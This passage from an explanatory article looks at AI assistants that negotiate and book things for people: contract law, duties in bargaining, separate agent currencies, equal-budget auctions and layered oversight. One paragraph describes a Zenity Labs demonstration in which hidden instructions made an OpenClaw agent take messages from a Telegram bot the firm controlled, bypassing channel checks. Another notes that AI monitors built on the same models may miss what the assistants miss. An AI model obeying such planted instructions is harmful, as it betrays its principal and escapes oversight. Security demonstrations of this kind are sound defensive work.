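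Existing law already covers some dealings between automated agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2020, Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. To decide whether the side that gained had exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer had known. This test is harder to apply to an AI assistant whose developer did not write its bargaining moves.

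### Duties to the client and to the other side

An assistant can make a binding contract and still represent its principal badly or treat the other side unfairly. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. According to Colliander, the company has considered having users sign a document setting out the assistant's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an assistant should consult its principal during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

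Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but a statement about what the client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. By that standard, Ruth's assistant could claim that she won't take less than £260 for the bicycle even if she would, but it could not claim that the old brakes were new.

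Anthropic's researchers also compared AI agents to stockbrokers, Colliander reports. An American broker must look for the best available price and pass a licensing exam. AI agents may likewise need a certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. The comparison is weaker on penalties, because a lawyer or broker who breaks the rules can lose a career, while an assistant has nothing to lose. The penalty would have to fall on its maker or user instead. The cost of certification might also push small developers out of the market.

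### Separate markets and equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* also considers keeping agents' markets partly separate from the human economy. It uses *permeability* to mean how much events in one can affect the other. For example, agents might have their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash in their markets would spread less easily to the human economy.

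The paper acknowledges that a fully sealed market would be useless because people want real hotel rooms and dinners. A separate currency therefore offers only limited protection. It could contain a runaway price like that of the fly book, but it wouldn't stop assistants from holding every table in town and leaving the restaurants empty.

A special currency could do more to offset unequal bargaining power. The paper adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same budget and bids for scarce goods. Suppose Ruth and Tom each have 100 credits. Tom's assistant bids 80 for a table on Friday and wins, which leaves him with little for theatre tickets later. The outcome passes Dworkin's *envy test* if neither of them would rather have the other's purchases and remaining credits. An assistant could also receive credits for giving way. If two assistants are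 trying to book the same hotel room, one can give it up and spend the credits it receives on something its principal cares about more.

Nobody has yet shown that this works among people's assistants, and the paper recommends starting with small supervised trials, such as running a university's energy grid. It also points out that a more capable assistant may still bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without assistants would need another way to take part. And the equality would disappear if Tom could buy Ruth's credits for cash.

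### Assistants that never joined

Some assistants will have owners who have not agreed to any of these proposals. The table shows what such an assistant can still do under each one.

| Proposal | Who can enforce it | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits, auctions and batches | The restaurant or platform | Very little, unless it can get the same thing elsewhere |
| Message checks | Whoever runs the channel | Move the conversation to another channel |
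| Circuit breakers | Each platform separately | Carry on trading on another platform |
| Considerate training | The assistant's maker | Take what considerate assistants leave |
| Safe Pareto improvements | The two principals | Bargain as before, since the change needs both sides |
| Identity and records | Anyone who refuses unidentified agents | Deal with those who don't check |
| Professional duties | Regulators and courts | Use a model made or run where the duties don't apply |
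| Equal budgets | The operator of the market | Buy outside it with ordinary money |

Rules attached to a scarce resource are the hardest to avoid. Every assistant that wants a table at the Anchor, whoever made the assistant, has to pay the Anchor's deposit. Restraint that agents learn in training is much easier to exploit. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource will soon lose out to those whose agents don't.

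An outsider may also draw members out of a scheme. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from a Telegram bot that the firm controlled. Any checks on the agent's original channel would not have applied to those messages.

Members could refuse to deal with unidentified assistants, and *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of making such dealings illegal. This would protect members but also shut out people who run an open-source assistant on their own computer, with no company to vouch for it. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with an earlier one in web security. Let's Encrypt, a free, automated issuer of certificates, helped to close that earlier gap, but no equivalent exists for agents.

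### Cheap agreement and unequal power

People who study these proposals disagree about how assistants will change bargaining. Optimists expect agreements to become easier to reach. *Virtual Agent Economies* imagines assistants negotiating far more often than people could and using much of their computing power to find arrangements that suit everyone. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large tournament of negotiation prompts, told the *Financial Times* that powerful models could also bring bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative.

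Vaccaro added that the gap could instead widen if the strongest assistants go mainly to those with the most resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes how such a gap might keep growing, as a better assistant wins better deals, which then pay for an even better assistant. The unequal results in Project Deal fit the first step, but they don't show that the advantage accumulates.

People could also lose control of the process even if the deals are fair. Anthropic's paper on multi-agent systems argues that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes layers of oversight in which AI monitors watch the market, automatic systems freeze suspicious transactions, and people judge only the hardest cases.

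Suppose assistants make 100 million deals a day and the automatic layers refer one in 100,000 to people. That would leave 1,000 cases a day for people to judge, which a large agency could manage. But they would see only the deals the monitors had flagged, and monitors built on the same models as the assistants could miss the same problems the assistants do. Regular checks of randomly chosen deals would reveal some of what the monitors miss, but would require more human work.

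The two sides mostly agree that assistants will make bargaining faster, but they disagree about whether people will keep a real choice about using one. If assistants book most restaurant tables within seconds of their becoming free, someone who prefers to telephone will find the restaurant full, and will have to get an assistant or eat at home. A restaurant could prevent this by holding back a few tables for callers, but those tables might stay empty on a quiet night.
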